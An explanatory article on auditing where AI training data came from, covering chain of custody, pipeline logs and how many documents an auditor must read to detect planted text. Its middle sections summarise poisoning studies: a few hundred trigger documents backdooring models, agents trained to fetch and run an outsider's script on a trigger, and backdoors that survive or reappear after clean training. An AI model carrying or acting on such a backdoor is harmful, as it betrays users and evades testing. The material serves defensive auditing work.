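# Auditing where AI training data came from, and what a clean pipeline log can prove

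## How a training corpus is assembled and what an audit is asked to certify

A training corpus is all the text, code or images an AI model learns from. For a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding agents, the corpus usually contains trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), most of them from the public web. Developers keep records of how they gathered and cleaned this material. A provenance audit checks those records and as much of the underlying data as the auditor can access.

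Provenance means where a piece of data came from, who made it and what anyone has done to it since. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 95 publications, defines it slightly differently, as "a record that describes the origins and processing of data". A document has a history even if nobody wrote it down, so an audit has to work out how much of that history the record covers.

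### From website to auditor

The data starts as a page that somebody writes and a website's server sends to whoever requests it. Some requests come from crawlers, programs that follow links and save what they receive. A few developers run their own crawlers, but many start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Everything that happens to a page before the developer's own software fetches it counts as upstream.

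The dataset maintainer then extracts the readable text from the archive's raw files, discards most of it and publishes the rest. *CuraWeb* (2026) describes a dataset drawn from twelve years of Common Crawl snapshots. Exact deduplication, which removes identical copies of documents, cut 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion, and a blocklist of spam and adult sites reduced the total to 39.1 billion. Together, these two steps removed almost four in five documents before the finer quality filters began.

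After a maintainer publishes a dataset, two groups can name it as their source and still train on different text. The Allen Institute for AI publishes Dolma 3 Mix, which *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes as the 6-trillion-token dataset behind the institute's own open models. *SwaFlow* (2026) trained different models on a downloaded copy. Parts of the web text were marked for removal as duplicates, but there was no statement of how to remove them, so *SwaFlow* left them in. The marked text appeared in 14.3% of documents but made up only 1.63% of the bytes. *SwaFlow* discloses the deviation, which does not harm its comparisons because they are all internal. The deviation still fits the description in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) of AI development as a supply chain whose failures appear where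 one organisation's work passes to another.

The developer combines downloaded datasets with other material and trains the model. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a typical mix: 20.7 trillion tokens from web crawls, code repositories, PDF documents and large-scale synthetic data (text generated by other models). The developer's software records each collection and cleaning step, and sometimes each document, in a pipeline log. One organisation often fills several of these roles; the Allen Institute, for example, is both maintainer and developer.

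The auditor comes last, and may receive the log alone, the log and the files, or the model as well. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) sorts models by how much outsiders can see. Outsiders can use closed models only through the company's service. Open-weight models come with the trained parameters but patchy information about data. Open-source models come with parameters, data and recipe. The paper adds a further tier, in which anyone can replay a training step and compare the result bit for bit with the published run. Most audits of commercial models concern closed or open-weight systems, where the auditor sees what the developer agrees to show.

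A hypothetical corpus of 10 billion documents, averaging 1,000 tokens each, would contain 10 trillion tokens. That size is unremarkable, since Ettinger and colleagues released 9 trillion tokens of cleaned source text for pretraining alone.

| Part of the corpus | Documents | Share | Who shaped it before the developer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web crawls | 9 billion | 90% | Site owners, anyone able to post on or edit their pages, and the crawler or archive |
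| Inherited or bought datasets | 0.6 billion | 6% | The original sources, plus a maintainer or seller |
| Machine-written text | 0.4 billion | 4% | The model that wrote it, and whoever supplied that model's training data |

Inherited and machine-written text make up only a tenth of the documents, but they have longer histories. Hohensinner and colleagues warn that when one model trains on another's output, the older model's unknown sources form a second layer beneath the new model's.

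### How training works and what poisoning does to it

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The model works through the corpus in batches, predicts each next token, and adjusts its internal numbers, or weights, to reduce the error. Ettinger and colleagues describe a main run of up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by 100 billion chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and then 50 or 100 billion more that teach the model to handle long documents. They also distinguish a data pool, the cleaned text available for training, from a data mix, the tokens the model actually trains on. A mix can repeat parts of the pool and leave others out, so an auditor with a complete log of the pool still doesn't know which text the model trained on, or how many times.

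Post-training turns the resulting model into an assistant or an agent. The Olmo 3 models go through a common sequence. They first imitate example answers, then learn from pairs of better and worse answers, and then practise on problems whose solutions software can check. The datasets are usually far smaller than a pretraining corpus. People or other models write much of the material specifically for post-training, so its provenance differs considerably from that of a crawled page.

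Poisoning means placing content in training data in order to change how the trained model behaves. It works because a language model learns its behaviour from the data, so a person who can alter the data has some influence over the behaviour. The web is full of errors, spam and propaganda that can also damage a model, but such text isn't poisoning unless someone put it there for that purpose. The same false sentence could be a mistake on one site and deliberate poisoning on another.

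Poisoning can give a model a backdoor, which is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase. Without the trigger the model responds normally, so ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the backdoor. This makes backdoors a difficult problem for anyone who would rather test the finished model than examine its training data. A few hundred documents can be enough to create one.

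### Chain of custody, for exhibits and for web pages

Auditors borrowed the idea of a chain of custody from the handling of physical evidence. The *chain of custody* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, describes a process that documents each person who handled an item, the date and time it was collected or transferred, and the purpose of the transfer. *Maintaining a Chain of Custody*, a National Institute of Justice training page for US investigators, describes the steps involved. Whoever recovers an item initials and seals it, the agency keeps it in a locked room, the carrier uses tracked shipping, and each new holder signs.

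A chain of custody serves a narrow legal purpose. Giannelli (1996), in *Forensic Science*, explains that a party offering an object in court must show that it is genuine and in "substantially the same condition as when the crime was committed". A serial number can identify a pistol, but a bag of powder has none, so the party needs a chain of custody. For a computer file, a cryptographic hash works much like a serial number. It is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes. In a training corpus, a chain of custody is an unbroken record of who held the data and what each holder did to it, with hashes in place of the seals used on physical evidence.

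The analogy to physical evidence fails at the start of the chain of custody. A knife has a condition at the time of the crime, and custody preserves that condition until the trial. A live web page has no comparable moment, because its owner can rewrite it daily. Peplinski observes in *Old websites seldom die*, a column for Michigan lawyers, that something visible on a site one day may disappear the next, sometimes because a litigant scrubbed it and sometimes because the marketing department changed the wording. A crawler captures one version. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the National Security Agency and partners in the United States, Australia, New Zealand and Britain, says that no trusted curator of crawled data ever held an original version that anyone could hash. The earliest hash an auditor can hope for is therefore one taken when the crawler fetched the page.

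Websites also don't sign the pages they serve. Most web traffic travels under TLS, the encryption behind the padlock in a browser, but a saved TLS session doesn't prove what a site sent. ArchiveTeam's *Frequently Asked Questions*, from a volunteer group that preserves websites, explains that the group can't accept such sessions as proof of other people's captures because anyone able to verify the data can also forge it. TLS assures the crawler, at the time, that nobody altered the page in transit, but it gives the crawler nothing that would convince a third party later.

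Courts have run into the same difficulty with archived pages. In *Best Evidence and the Wayback Machine*, Eltgroth (2009) separates two questions about a printout from the Internet Archive, the non-profit library that runs the Wayback Machine. The first is whether the printout matches the page on the archive's server. The second, where it matters, is whether the original page accurately showed what the site's owner had put there. With a good archive, a court can answer the first question, but the second concerns events on a machine the archive doesn't run.

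*How Two New Rules for Self Authentication Will Save You Time* (2016) describes a related ruling in *United States v. Browne*, a criminal case that depended on Facebook chats. A US appeals court held that Facebook's business records could confirm that messages passed between certain accounts at particular times. The records could not verify what the messages said, because Facebook neither checked the substance nor relied on it in running its business. A crawler's records have much the same limit. They can establish an address, a time and a set of bytes, but they can't verify what the content says.

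### The custody, process and content claims

"Certify the training data" can mean at least three things, and an audit goes wrong early if the parties don't agree on which.

The custody claim is that the stored files contain the same bytes the crawler or downloader fetched. For the 9 billion crawled documents in the invented corpus, the auditor would want a hash recorded at the time of the fetch that matches a hash of the file today. For the 0.6 billion inherited or bought documents, the auditor compares the file with what the maintainer published or the seller delivered, so the claim doesn't cover anything that happened before then.

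The process claim is that the developer applied these steps, in this order, with these settings. *CuraWeb* makes a claim of this kind when it reports a reduction from 184.9 billion to 41.4 billion documents. Somebody with the raw files and the code could rerun that step and check the count. Some steps are harder to rerun. The filters in *JoyAI-LLM Flash* include language models that score each document for factual accuracy, coherence and other qualities, so an auditor would need those exact models as well as the code.

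The content claim is that nothing in the corpus was placed there to change the model. Most people mean this claim when they ask whether training data is safe. Unlike the other claims, it concerns the intentions of strangers. It also covers every document, and a person reading one document per second without stopping would need about 317 years to read 10 billion.

The National Security Agency and its partners ask for all three. For custody, they want dataset curators to attach hashes to raw data and users to check those hashes at download. For process, they would like curators and model providers to attest to their filtering methods and supply evidence such as test results. (An attestation is a signed statement that a named party or machine performed a given step on given inputs.) For content, they want curators to certify, to the best of their ability, that a dataset contained no malicious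 or inaccurate material when they published it. Companies that supply large general-purpose models should certify only that their training data contained no *known* compromised data, which a developer who never looked could truthfully sign. The agencies call filtering malicious data at web scale a best-effort endeavour and say nobody can yet prescribe precise methods for it.

A pipeline log, once the auditor has reason to trust it, is good evidence for the custody and process claims. It can't establish the content claim alone, because text may have been planted on a page before the log begins. Ojewale and colleagues propose a pretraining record that lists the sources and licences of each part of the corpus, the collection method, the filtering and deduplication policies, the dataset versions used in training, and any approvals and waivers. Such a record would be a great improvement on scattered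 emails and configuration files, but it would document custody, process and permission rather than content.

### Who asks for an audit

Developers have the most immediate use for an audit, and its timing matters a lot to them. A team that finds a suspicious source before training can remove it with some engineering work. After training, the team may have to train the model again. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that their 32-billion-parameter model took about 56 days to train on a cluster of 1,024 processors, which would cost $2.75 million at market rates, and that model is modest by commercial standards.

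Buyers must decide whether to buy a system whose training data they will probably never see. The National Security Agency and its partners wrote mainly for such buyers, including defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, and advise them to consider requiring formal certification from dataset and model providers. A buyer could make the audit result a condition of the contract, or restrict the model to uses where a hidden behaviour would do little damage.

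Regulators want records that let them reconstruct what happened and who authorised it. Ojewale and colleagues point to Article 12 of the EU AI Act, which requires automatic logging in high-risk systems so that authorities can verify that a system operated as intended. That requirement covers systems in operation, but a regulator investigating a model's odd behaviour would also want to trace the records back into the training data. A provenance audit would show how far back those records go.

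Researchers use audit results to decide whether two models are comparable, or whether a behaviour traces to particular documents. Some researchers, along with copyright holders and patients, only want to know whether a particular text was in the training set. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) develops tests for this and tries them on copyrighted books, scientific papers, synthetic text and medical question-and-answer records. Learning that a model trained on her novel is enough for an author who wanted to know whether it was used, but an auditor looking for poisoning would still have to ask why a document was there.

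## Deciding how little planted text the audit must be able to find

A random sample of a thousand documents would almost certainly include some planted text if one document in ten were planted, but almost certainly include none if only 250 in 10 billion were. Finding nothing suspicious in the sample is therefore much stronger evidence against large amounts of planted text than against small amounts. Before anybody starts reading, the auditor and the client should agree on a detection target, which is the smallest amount of planted text the auditor must be able to find and the probability of finding it.

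The obvious starting point is the smallest amount of planted text that has changed a model's behaviour in an experiment. Several teams have poisoned their own models to measure this, and their results range from under a hundred examples to hundreds of thousands of documents, depending on the behaviour, the stage of training and the training that followed.

### How much planted text it takes

Researchers used to express poisoning as a percentage of the training data. That made large models look safer, because an attacker would have to plant more text to reach the same percentage of a larger corpus. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and the larger ones trained on more text, up to 260 billion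 tokens. Each corpus contained 100, 250 or 500 planted documents, which were meant to teach the model a deliberately harmless behaviour, writing gibberish after a trigger phrase.

Planting 100 documents did not create a working backdoor, but planting 250 did at every model size. The team measured success by perplexity, a score that rises as text becomes less predictable. A rise of 50 means visibly broken text, and by the end of training the trigger raised the score by more than 200. The planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. The backdoor worked both when this was 0.0035% of the training text, for a 600-million-parameter model, and when it was less than a twentieth of that share, 0.00016%, for the 13-billion-parameter model.

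Two further experiments in the same paper also found that the number of planted examples mattered more than their share of the text. In one, the researchers resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. How well this worked depended on the number of planted examples the model had seen, whether they made up 0.1% or 5% of the text. The other experiment used fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset, to make a chat model answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how well the trigger worked.

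In the invented corpus, 250 documents would be one in 40 million. Applying the number there is an extrapolation, since 10 trillion tokens is almost forty times the largest corpus in the study. Anthropic, an AI developer whose researchers worked on the study, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that producing gibberish is very different from stealing data, so the result doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model to do that. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives realistic post-training.

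Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this with a dangerous behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained three models from scratch, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. The models used the design of Qwen3, a family of open-weight models. Clean post-training, modelled on the Olmo 3 sequence, then turned each model into an agent that issues commands to a computer. When a trigger appeared, the poisoned agent was supposed to download and run a script from an outsider's server. The main trigger was a company's name in a file path, which could easily occur in a user's own request. Planted text made up 0.1% of the tokens, or about half a million short documents.

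The backdoor survived. Hu and colleagues made 32 attempts at each test prompt and counted a success if the agent issued the command at least once. By that measure, the 4-billion-parameter model failed on 92.7% of prompts, the 1.7-billion-parameter model on 51.9% and the smallest on 13.1%. The single-attempt rates were 50.9%, 10.9% and 0.7%. The team prefers the 32-attempt measure because a deployed agent meets many users and an attacker needs only one success. That is a fair argument, but the single-attempt rate is more useful to a buyer who wants to know the risk in one session. Results also varied widely by chance, with three training runs of the 1.7-billion-parameter model using the same recipe ranging from 24.4% to 83.5% on the 32-attempt measure.

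Ordinary testing would have missed the poisoning. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for a clean one, and the finished agents almost never issued the command without the trigger.

The effect was much weaker at lower doses. Hu and colleagues did only one run per dose, on the 4-billion-parameter model, with a different trigger, a string of characters that doesn't occur in normal text. With 50,000 planted documents (0.01% of tokens), the agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 0.8% of prompts. With 2,500 documents (0.0005%), it did so on 1.4% of prompts, or in 0.07% of attempts. A smaller dose shouldn't have a larger effect, so the difference is probably noise. But the effect looks real, because the same tasks without the trigger produced no such commands. In other runs, 250 documents had no effect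 at any of the three model sizes.

Hu and colleagues used ten times as many documents to plant a dangerous behaviour as the earlier study used for gibberish, but the total amount of text was similar. Their 2,500 documents were much shorter, at roughly 200 tokens each, so together they held about 500,000 tokens, compared with 420,000 in the earlier study. An auditor should therefore set the target in tokens as well as documents.

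The number of planted examples needed also depends on the behaviour being planted. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which tried to make an agent use its software tools in hidden ways. Again, success depended on the number of planted examples rather than their share of the data. But no run with fewer than 750 planted examples succeeded, even when they made up 49% of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000.

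### What later training removes

If clean post-training reliably erased planted behaviour, an auditor could accept missing much more planted text. Two studies from 2026 provide some evidence that it does.

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues mainly studied how planted comments reach a corpus, but they also trained models on such text. They planted opinions favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, in the pretraining data of models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They then measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a passage praising the promoted company than to the same passage with the names swapped. When planted text made up 0.1% of tokens, that rate rose by about 19 to 21 percentage points at every model size.

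Clean fine-tuning then removed most of it, and removed more from larger models. The 65-million-parameter model kept 7.4 of its 18.6 points, or about 40%. The 709-million model kept 0.9 of 20.7 and the 1.3-billion model 2.6 of 19.0, both under 15%. The largest model kept less than the smallest even though, with the planted share fixed, it was trained on twenty times as much planted text.

In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) poisoned the fine-tuning data instead. They fine-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 taught the model to refuse harmful requests. Altering 2% of the refusals, or 90 examples, made models comply with more than 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. Training on clean pairs of better and worse answers (preference training) then reduced this rate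 to almost zero.

But the model hadn't entirely unlearned the behaviour. The team poisoned 5% of the data for a form of preference training in which a separate model learns to score answers. This data and the poisoned fine-tuning data each had almost no effect alone, but together they brought the behaviour back in all but the smallest model. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that clean preference training had deactivated the backdoor rather than eliminated it. An auditor who tests only the finished model could therefore pass a fine-tuning dataset that becomes dangerous when somebody changes the data for the next training stage.

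| Study | Planted during | Planted behaviour | Clean training afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Pretraining | Gibberish after a trigger | No full post-training | 250 documents enough at every size |
| Hu and colleagues | Pretraining | Running an outsider's script after a trigger | Fine-tuning, preference training, practice on checkable tasks | Survived, more strongly in larger models |
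| Graf and colleagues | Pretraining | Preference for one company, with no trigger | Fine-tuning | Mostly faded, especially in larger models |
| Sanderson and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Answering harmful requests after a trigger | Preference training | Almost zero, but recoverable |

Hu and colleagues found that larger models kept more of the planted behaviour, while Graf and colleagues found that they kept less. The trigger is a more likely explanation than model size, which can't fully account for the difference because the two studies' size ranges overlap. A general preference for Boeing has no trigger, so any training that changes how the model answers questions may weaken it. Clean data rarely contains a backdoor's trigger, so clean training may leave the backdoor intact. Hu and colleagues similarly suggest that post-training teaches an agent to use tools without correcting the false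 belief it picked up in pretraining. By contrast, the preference training that suppressed Sanderson and colleagues' backdoor rewarded harmless answers, which is nearly the opposite of what the backdoor did.

The planted text also differed, since Graf and colleagues repeated 40 short passages per experiment, while Hu and colleagues used a large and varied collection. The scores aren't comparable either. One measures a shift in probabilities, and the other counts any success in 32 attempts, which turned a single-attempt rate of 0.7% into 13.1%. Nobody has yet varied these factors one at a time, so the explanations remain guesses. Even without a settled explanation, one study shows a dangerous backdoor surviving three stages of clean post-training, which is enough reason for an auditor not to relax the target on the assumption that later training will remove backdoors.

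### Choosing a number for the invented corpus

For pretraining data, 250 documents (or 420,000 tokens) is a sensible strict target because it is the smallest amount in these studies that reliably gave a pretrained model a backdoor. A client might object that the backdoor only produced gibberish and that 250 documents had no effect in Hu and colleagues' tests. The client could reasonably choose 2,500 documents instead, the smallest number that produced a dangerous action, though only rarely.

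Souly and colleagues' results and those in *SilentCall* suggest that the number of planted documents matters more than their share of the corpus, so an auditor who chose a far looser target would be going against most of the evidence. There is still a case for one, because Hu and colleagues ran their lowest dose on a corpus of only one size, and that run can't show whether the number or the share mattered. If the share matters for complicated behaviour, 0.0005% of the invented corpus would be 50 million tokens, or 50,000 documents of average length, and the 0.1% dose would be 10 million documents.

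The audit must be able to find a much smaller amount of planted text in post-training data, since 90 altered examples were enough for Sanderson and colleagues before preference training. These datasets are also small enough to read in full. At a minute per example, one person could read all 24,500 examples in about 410 hours, and a team could do it in a couple of weeks. Pretraining data is too large for this, so the auditor has to take a sample.

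### How many documents somebody has to read

Suppose a corpus of N documents contains k planted ones, and the auditor draws n documents at random. A reader who has a planted document in front of them recognises it with probability q. The probability that any one draw leads to a find is then the chance of drawing a planted document, k/N, multiplied by q. The probability of no find on that draw is 1 − qk/N, and over n draws it is (1 − qk/N)ⁿ. When qk/N is tiny, this is almost exactly exp(−nqk/N), where exp(x) means the constant e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. The probability of at least one find is therefore

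P = 1 − exp(−nqk/N)

If N = 10 billion, k = 250 and the reader is perfect (q = 1), then after a million documents nqk/N is 0.025 and P is about 2.5%. For P to reach 95%, nqk/N has to be about 3, which takes about 120 million documents.

| Planted documents (k) | Where the number comes from | Chance of a find in 1 million readings | Readings needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | Smallest success in Souly and colleagues | 2.5% | 120 million |
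| 2,500 | Smallest effect in Hu and colleagues, as a count | 22% | 12 million |
| 50,000 | The same effect, as a share | 99% | 600,000 |
| 10 million | Their 0.1% dose, as a share | Practically 100% | 3,000 |

At a minute per document, which is skimming for a text of 1,000 tokens, one person would need about eight working years to read a million documents and a thousand years to read all 120 million. Detecting the 0.1% dose would take only 3,000 readings, or 50 hours. Random reading can therefore reliably rule out massive poisoning with little labour, provided a reader can recognise it, but it is close to useless for finding 250 planted documents.

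The formula assumes that documents are drawn at random from the whole corpus, so it doesn't matter how the planted ones are bunched. Reading a thousand documents in each of a thousand files would be more convenient, but it could miss planted documents that all sit in a few unopened files. The formula also assumes that a reader can recognise a planted document on its own. Some planted text looks odd only because hundreds of pages repeat it, and a million random draws would be unlikely to reveal the repetition, because they would contain, on average, a fortieth of one planted document.

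The same calculation gives an upper limit on k after a clean result. Setting the chance of missing everything to 5% gives nqk/N = 3, so after n readings without a find, the limit is about 3N/(nq). Statisticians call the version with q = 1 the rule of three: after no events in n trials, the 95% upper limit on the rate is 3/n. By that rule, a million clean readings give a limit of three per million, or 30,000 planted documents in the invented corpus, which is 120 times the strict target. If the corpus did contain 30,000, an audit of a million documents would still find none of them about one time in twenty.

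Medical researchers have the same problem with side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who combine clinical studies, says that a report of zero events raises the questions of how many patients the researchers followed, for how long, and how thoroughly they looked. *Missing data as data* gives the example of burglaries in a city. If 99% of residents report none, burglary is at least rare, but we learn much less if we have that answer from only 10% of them, and a million documents is 0.01% of the invented corpus.

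Software can scan the whole corpus. A detector that flags one planted document in ten and one clean document in a thousand would flag about 25 of the 250 planted documents, along with 10 million clean ones. Planted documents would make up one in 400,000 of the flagged documents, compared with one in 40 million of the corpus. A perfect human reader would need to read about 1.2 million flagged documents for a 95% chance of finding a planted one. That is about a hundredth as many as without the detector, even though the detector misses most planted documents.

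Even that detector is hard to build. The quality filters developers already run won't work, since *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) found that they keep planted and clean text at similar rates. Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the defender can inspect the data and the model after the attacker has chosen the planted text. The defender does have that advantage, but with 250 planted documents among 10 billion, it helps only a defender who has some idea what to look for.

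### Estimating what readers miss

So far we have assumed a perfect reader. *SilentRetrieval* (2026) gives some idea of how well real readers do, although its planted documents were meant for a database that a model searches, not for training. Ten annotators with research experience in language processing judged 600 documents, 150 of each kind. They flagged 56.7% of one crude kind of planted text as suspicious, but only 14.7% of the most fluent kind and 7.3% of the harmless documents. With samples this small, the gap between 14.7% and 7.3% could be chance.

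If q were 0.147, a million readings would have a 0.4% chance of finding one of 250 planted documents, and a 95% chance would take more than 800 million readings. The upper limit on the number of planted documents after a million clean readings would rise from 30,000 to about 200,000. Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that readers recognized the planted text every time they flagged it. At a false-alarm rate of 7.3%, the readers would also flag 73,000 documents with no planted text, which the auditor would have to investigate.

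These figures come from other people's readers and planted text, so an auditor should measure q directly. One way is blind seeding, in which the auditor writes harmless test documents and mixes them into the sample without telling the readers which they are or how many there are. A test document might link an invented product to an invented phrase, which resembles a planted association but would do no damage if it got into training. The share that readers catch is an estimate of q. Software engineers did something similar in the 1970s, when they added known bugs to a program and used the share that testers missed to judge how many real bugs remained.

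The auditor should put the seeds only in the readers' copy, never in the corpus that the developer will train on. The auditor should also keep a hash of each seed so that the developer can check that none has ended up in the training corpus.

Suppose readers catch 120 of 200 seeds. The estimate of q is then 0.6, plus or minus about 0.07 at 95% confidence. To meet the strict target, the auditor must read 200 million documents instead of 120 million, or about 226 million if q is at the lower end of the margin. If readers caught none of the 200 seeds, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 1.5% on q, and the auditor would do better to retrain the readers than to keep reading.

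Forensic laboratories have experience with planting test cases. The Houston Forensic Science Center slips them into the work of six sections, including toxicology, firearms and fingerprints (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019, *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*). Staff studied how evidence normally arrives in each section so that the test cases would look real. The disguise matters because, according to *Blind testing in firearms*, analysts may behave differently when they know they are being tested, which can inflate their accuracy. Planted text should therefore arrive in the same queue and format as everything else.

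Even good seeds will probably make q look too high, because people miss more targets when targets are rare. In an early experiment described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, cutting the share of images that contained a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate from 7% to 30%. With 200 seeds in a million documents, a reader meets one seed in every 5,000 documents. Real planted documents, at the strict target, are 8,000 times rarer than that, and no seeding scheme can reproduce such rarity. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) cites several experiments in which rarity raised the miss rate only when searchers learned after each answer whether they had been right. This is a reason to withhold readers' scores until they have finished reading.

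Seeds can also teach readers what to look for. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to find a rare letter T among Ls and mixed in extra trials that always contained one. The students then found more of the Ts in the ordinary trials. When there were two possible targets, they improved mainly at finding the one that appeared more often in the extra trials. Similarly, a reader who keeps seeing seeds about invented products may become very good at spotting those but no better at spotting a false claim about a real product. Searching for letters is different from reading, but the risk is plausible enough that an auditor should use several kinds of seed, from crude to fluent, and report q for each.

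The auditor also should not count on seeding to make readers better overall. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases into a simulated screening task did not improve detection over having two people read each image. A second reader is expensive, but if each reader catches 60% of planted documents and their misses are independent, together they catch 84%. In practice both will often miss the same fluent documents, so the auditor should also measure the pair's q with seeds.

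With q at 0.6, a million clean readings would support the statement that an audit of this kind had a 95% chance of finding recognisable planted text if 50,000 documents in the corpus contained it. That is 200 times the number Souly and colleagues needed.

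## Reading the pipeline log stage by stage

People will read only a tiny part of a corpus of 10 billion documents, but a good pipeline log covers all of it. The log records where each document came from, which steps it went through and which documents were dropped.

Suppose one of the 9 billion crawled documents in the invented corpus is an orchard's page about pruning apple trees. The corpus's pipeline is also invented, but its steps come from three real ones. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes the pipeline that turned 96 Common Crawl snapshots into FineWeb, a public dataset of 15 trillion tokens. *DataComp-LM* (2024) describes DCLM, a project that compares ways of filtering a single pool of 200 billion web documents. The third pipeline produced Dolma 3, the Allen Institute's data for its Olmo 3 models.

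### The archive record

Common Crawl stores what its crawler receives in WARC files (short for Web ARChive). The record of a captured page starts with named fields, continues with the headers the web server sent, and ends with the page's HTML, the code from which a browser draws the page. These fields matter most to an audit:

| Field | Value for the pruning page | Use to an auditor |
|---|---|---|
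| WARC-Record-ID | A long identifier ending in 41c7 | Follows this capture through later steps |
| WARC-Target-URI | The page's full web address | Identifies the page and its site |
| WARC-Date | 2024-03-02, 09:26:41 UTC | Dates the capture to the second |
| WARC-IP-Address | The server's numeric address | Shows which machine answered |
| WARC-Payload-Digest | A hash of the page's content | Reveals later changes to the stored page |
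| WARC-Truncated | Absent | Shows whether the crawler cut off a long page |

The record shows the address, time and content, but not who wrote the text, what the page looked like the day before, or whether the server shows human visitors something else.

The auditor should ask the developer to keep the record identifier, the name of the WARC file and the record's position in it, so that anyone can retrieve the original from the archive. Penedo and colleagues come close with FineWeb, publishing the identifier, snapshot, address, crawl date and WARC file path for every document. They don't include the hash, but an auditor can look it up in the archive.

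### Text extraction

The next program removes menus, advertisements and HTML code, and keeps what it takes to be the main text. A useful log entry would look like this:

```
record=41c7  step=extract  tool=trafilatura  version=1.8.1
in=48210 bytes  out=5932 characters  out_hash=9be2...
```

With the archive record and the same version of the tool, an auditor can repeat the step and compare hashes. The entry doesn't show what the tool threw away, which may include text that a human visitor would have read. Graf and colleagues simulated adding comments to web pages and found that Resiliparse, the extractor used for Dolma 3 and DCLM, kept 71.9% of the comments.

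The choice of extractor can also affect whether a page survives later stages of the pipeline. *Anti-AI in the Wild* reports a test in which researchers raised the number of links on generated pages from 5 to 60. In FineWeb's pipeline, whose extractor discards lists of links, 91.9% of the pages survived at both link counts. In the pipeline for C4, an older dataset, the researchers kept the full page text, and survival fell from 49.2% to 28.6%.

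Common Crawl also offers its own extracted text, in files called WET. *DataComp-LM* reports that models trained on WET text scored at least 2.5 points lower on a set of 22 tasks than models trained on the output of either of two other extractors, so the log should name the starting format. Ettinger and colleagues say in their main text that they extracted Dolma 3's web pages from WARC files, but in their appendix they say WET. The appendix is probably wrong, because Resiliparse works on HTML, which WET files don't contain, but an auditor would need the code or the log to be sure.

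For some snapshots, they also reused text that the DCLM project had extracted. For those pages, a log of their own pipeline would start after extraction, so the auditor would have to ask DCLM for the earlier part.

### Language and rule-based filters

A small classifier now estimates how likely the page is to be in English, and a set of rules checks its form:

```
record=41c7  step=language  model=fasttext-lid176  en=0.94  min=0.65  keep
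record=41c7  step=rules  config=v12  keep
   lines_ending_in_punctuation=0.58  min=0.12
   characters_in_repeated_lines=0.03  max=0.10
   lines_under_30_characters=0.41  max=0.67
```

FineWeb and Dolma 3 both use 0.65 as the English threshold, and the three rules above are FineWeb's own. Many pipelines would log only "keep". If the log also includes the scores, an auditor can see how narrowly a page passed and recalculate the result under a different threshold.

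The auditor should request the exact configuration and code version for every run, because a published description can contain errors. In the main text, Penedo and colleagues say that they remove pages if at least 0.1 of the characters are in repeated lines. An appendix table gives 0.01 for what must be the same rule, since both versions are reported to remove 12.47% of tokens. One of the numbers is wrong, and anyone rebuilding the filter from the paper would have to guess which.

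Some filters edit pages as well as rejecting them. Ettinger and colleagues delete lines containing phrases such as "items in cart" before deciding whether to keep the rest. Penedo and colleagues replace email addresses and public IP addresses in the released text. An edited page no longer matches its old hash, so the log must record a hash before and after each edit.

The auditor should also ask for the rejected documents, or at least their identifiers and the reasons for rejection. A list of identifiers and reasons would be small enough to store, though developers may object that there are too many rejections. Dolma 3's web pool was reduced from 252.6 billion documents to 9.7 billion. At the same survival rate, the invented corpus's 9 billion web documents would have come from about 234 billion captures, with 225 billion rejections. At 100 bytes per rejection, the list would take about 23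 terabytes, less than the 36.5 terabytes of text in Dolma 3's web pool. The developer needn't store the rejected text itself as long as the archive still has it.

### The learned quality classifier

Rules that filter out pages full of symbols can't identify good explanations, so many developers train a classifier to score pages by how closely they resemble text the developers like. The DCLM project's good examples were answers from an instruction dataset and popular posts from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. Its bad examples were ordinary web pages. The project kept the top-scoring 10% of documents.

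```
record=41c7  step=quality  model_hash=c07d...  score=0.21
cutoff=0.18  basis=top 10% of pool P3  keep
```

A top-10% cutoff depends on the other pages in the pool. If the developer added a billion higher-scoring pages, the pruning page could fail with the same score. The log should record the cutoff as a number and identify the pool used to set it. The auditor also needs the classifier file. Even a complete entry shows only that the page resembled the chosen examples.

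### Deduplication
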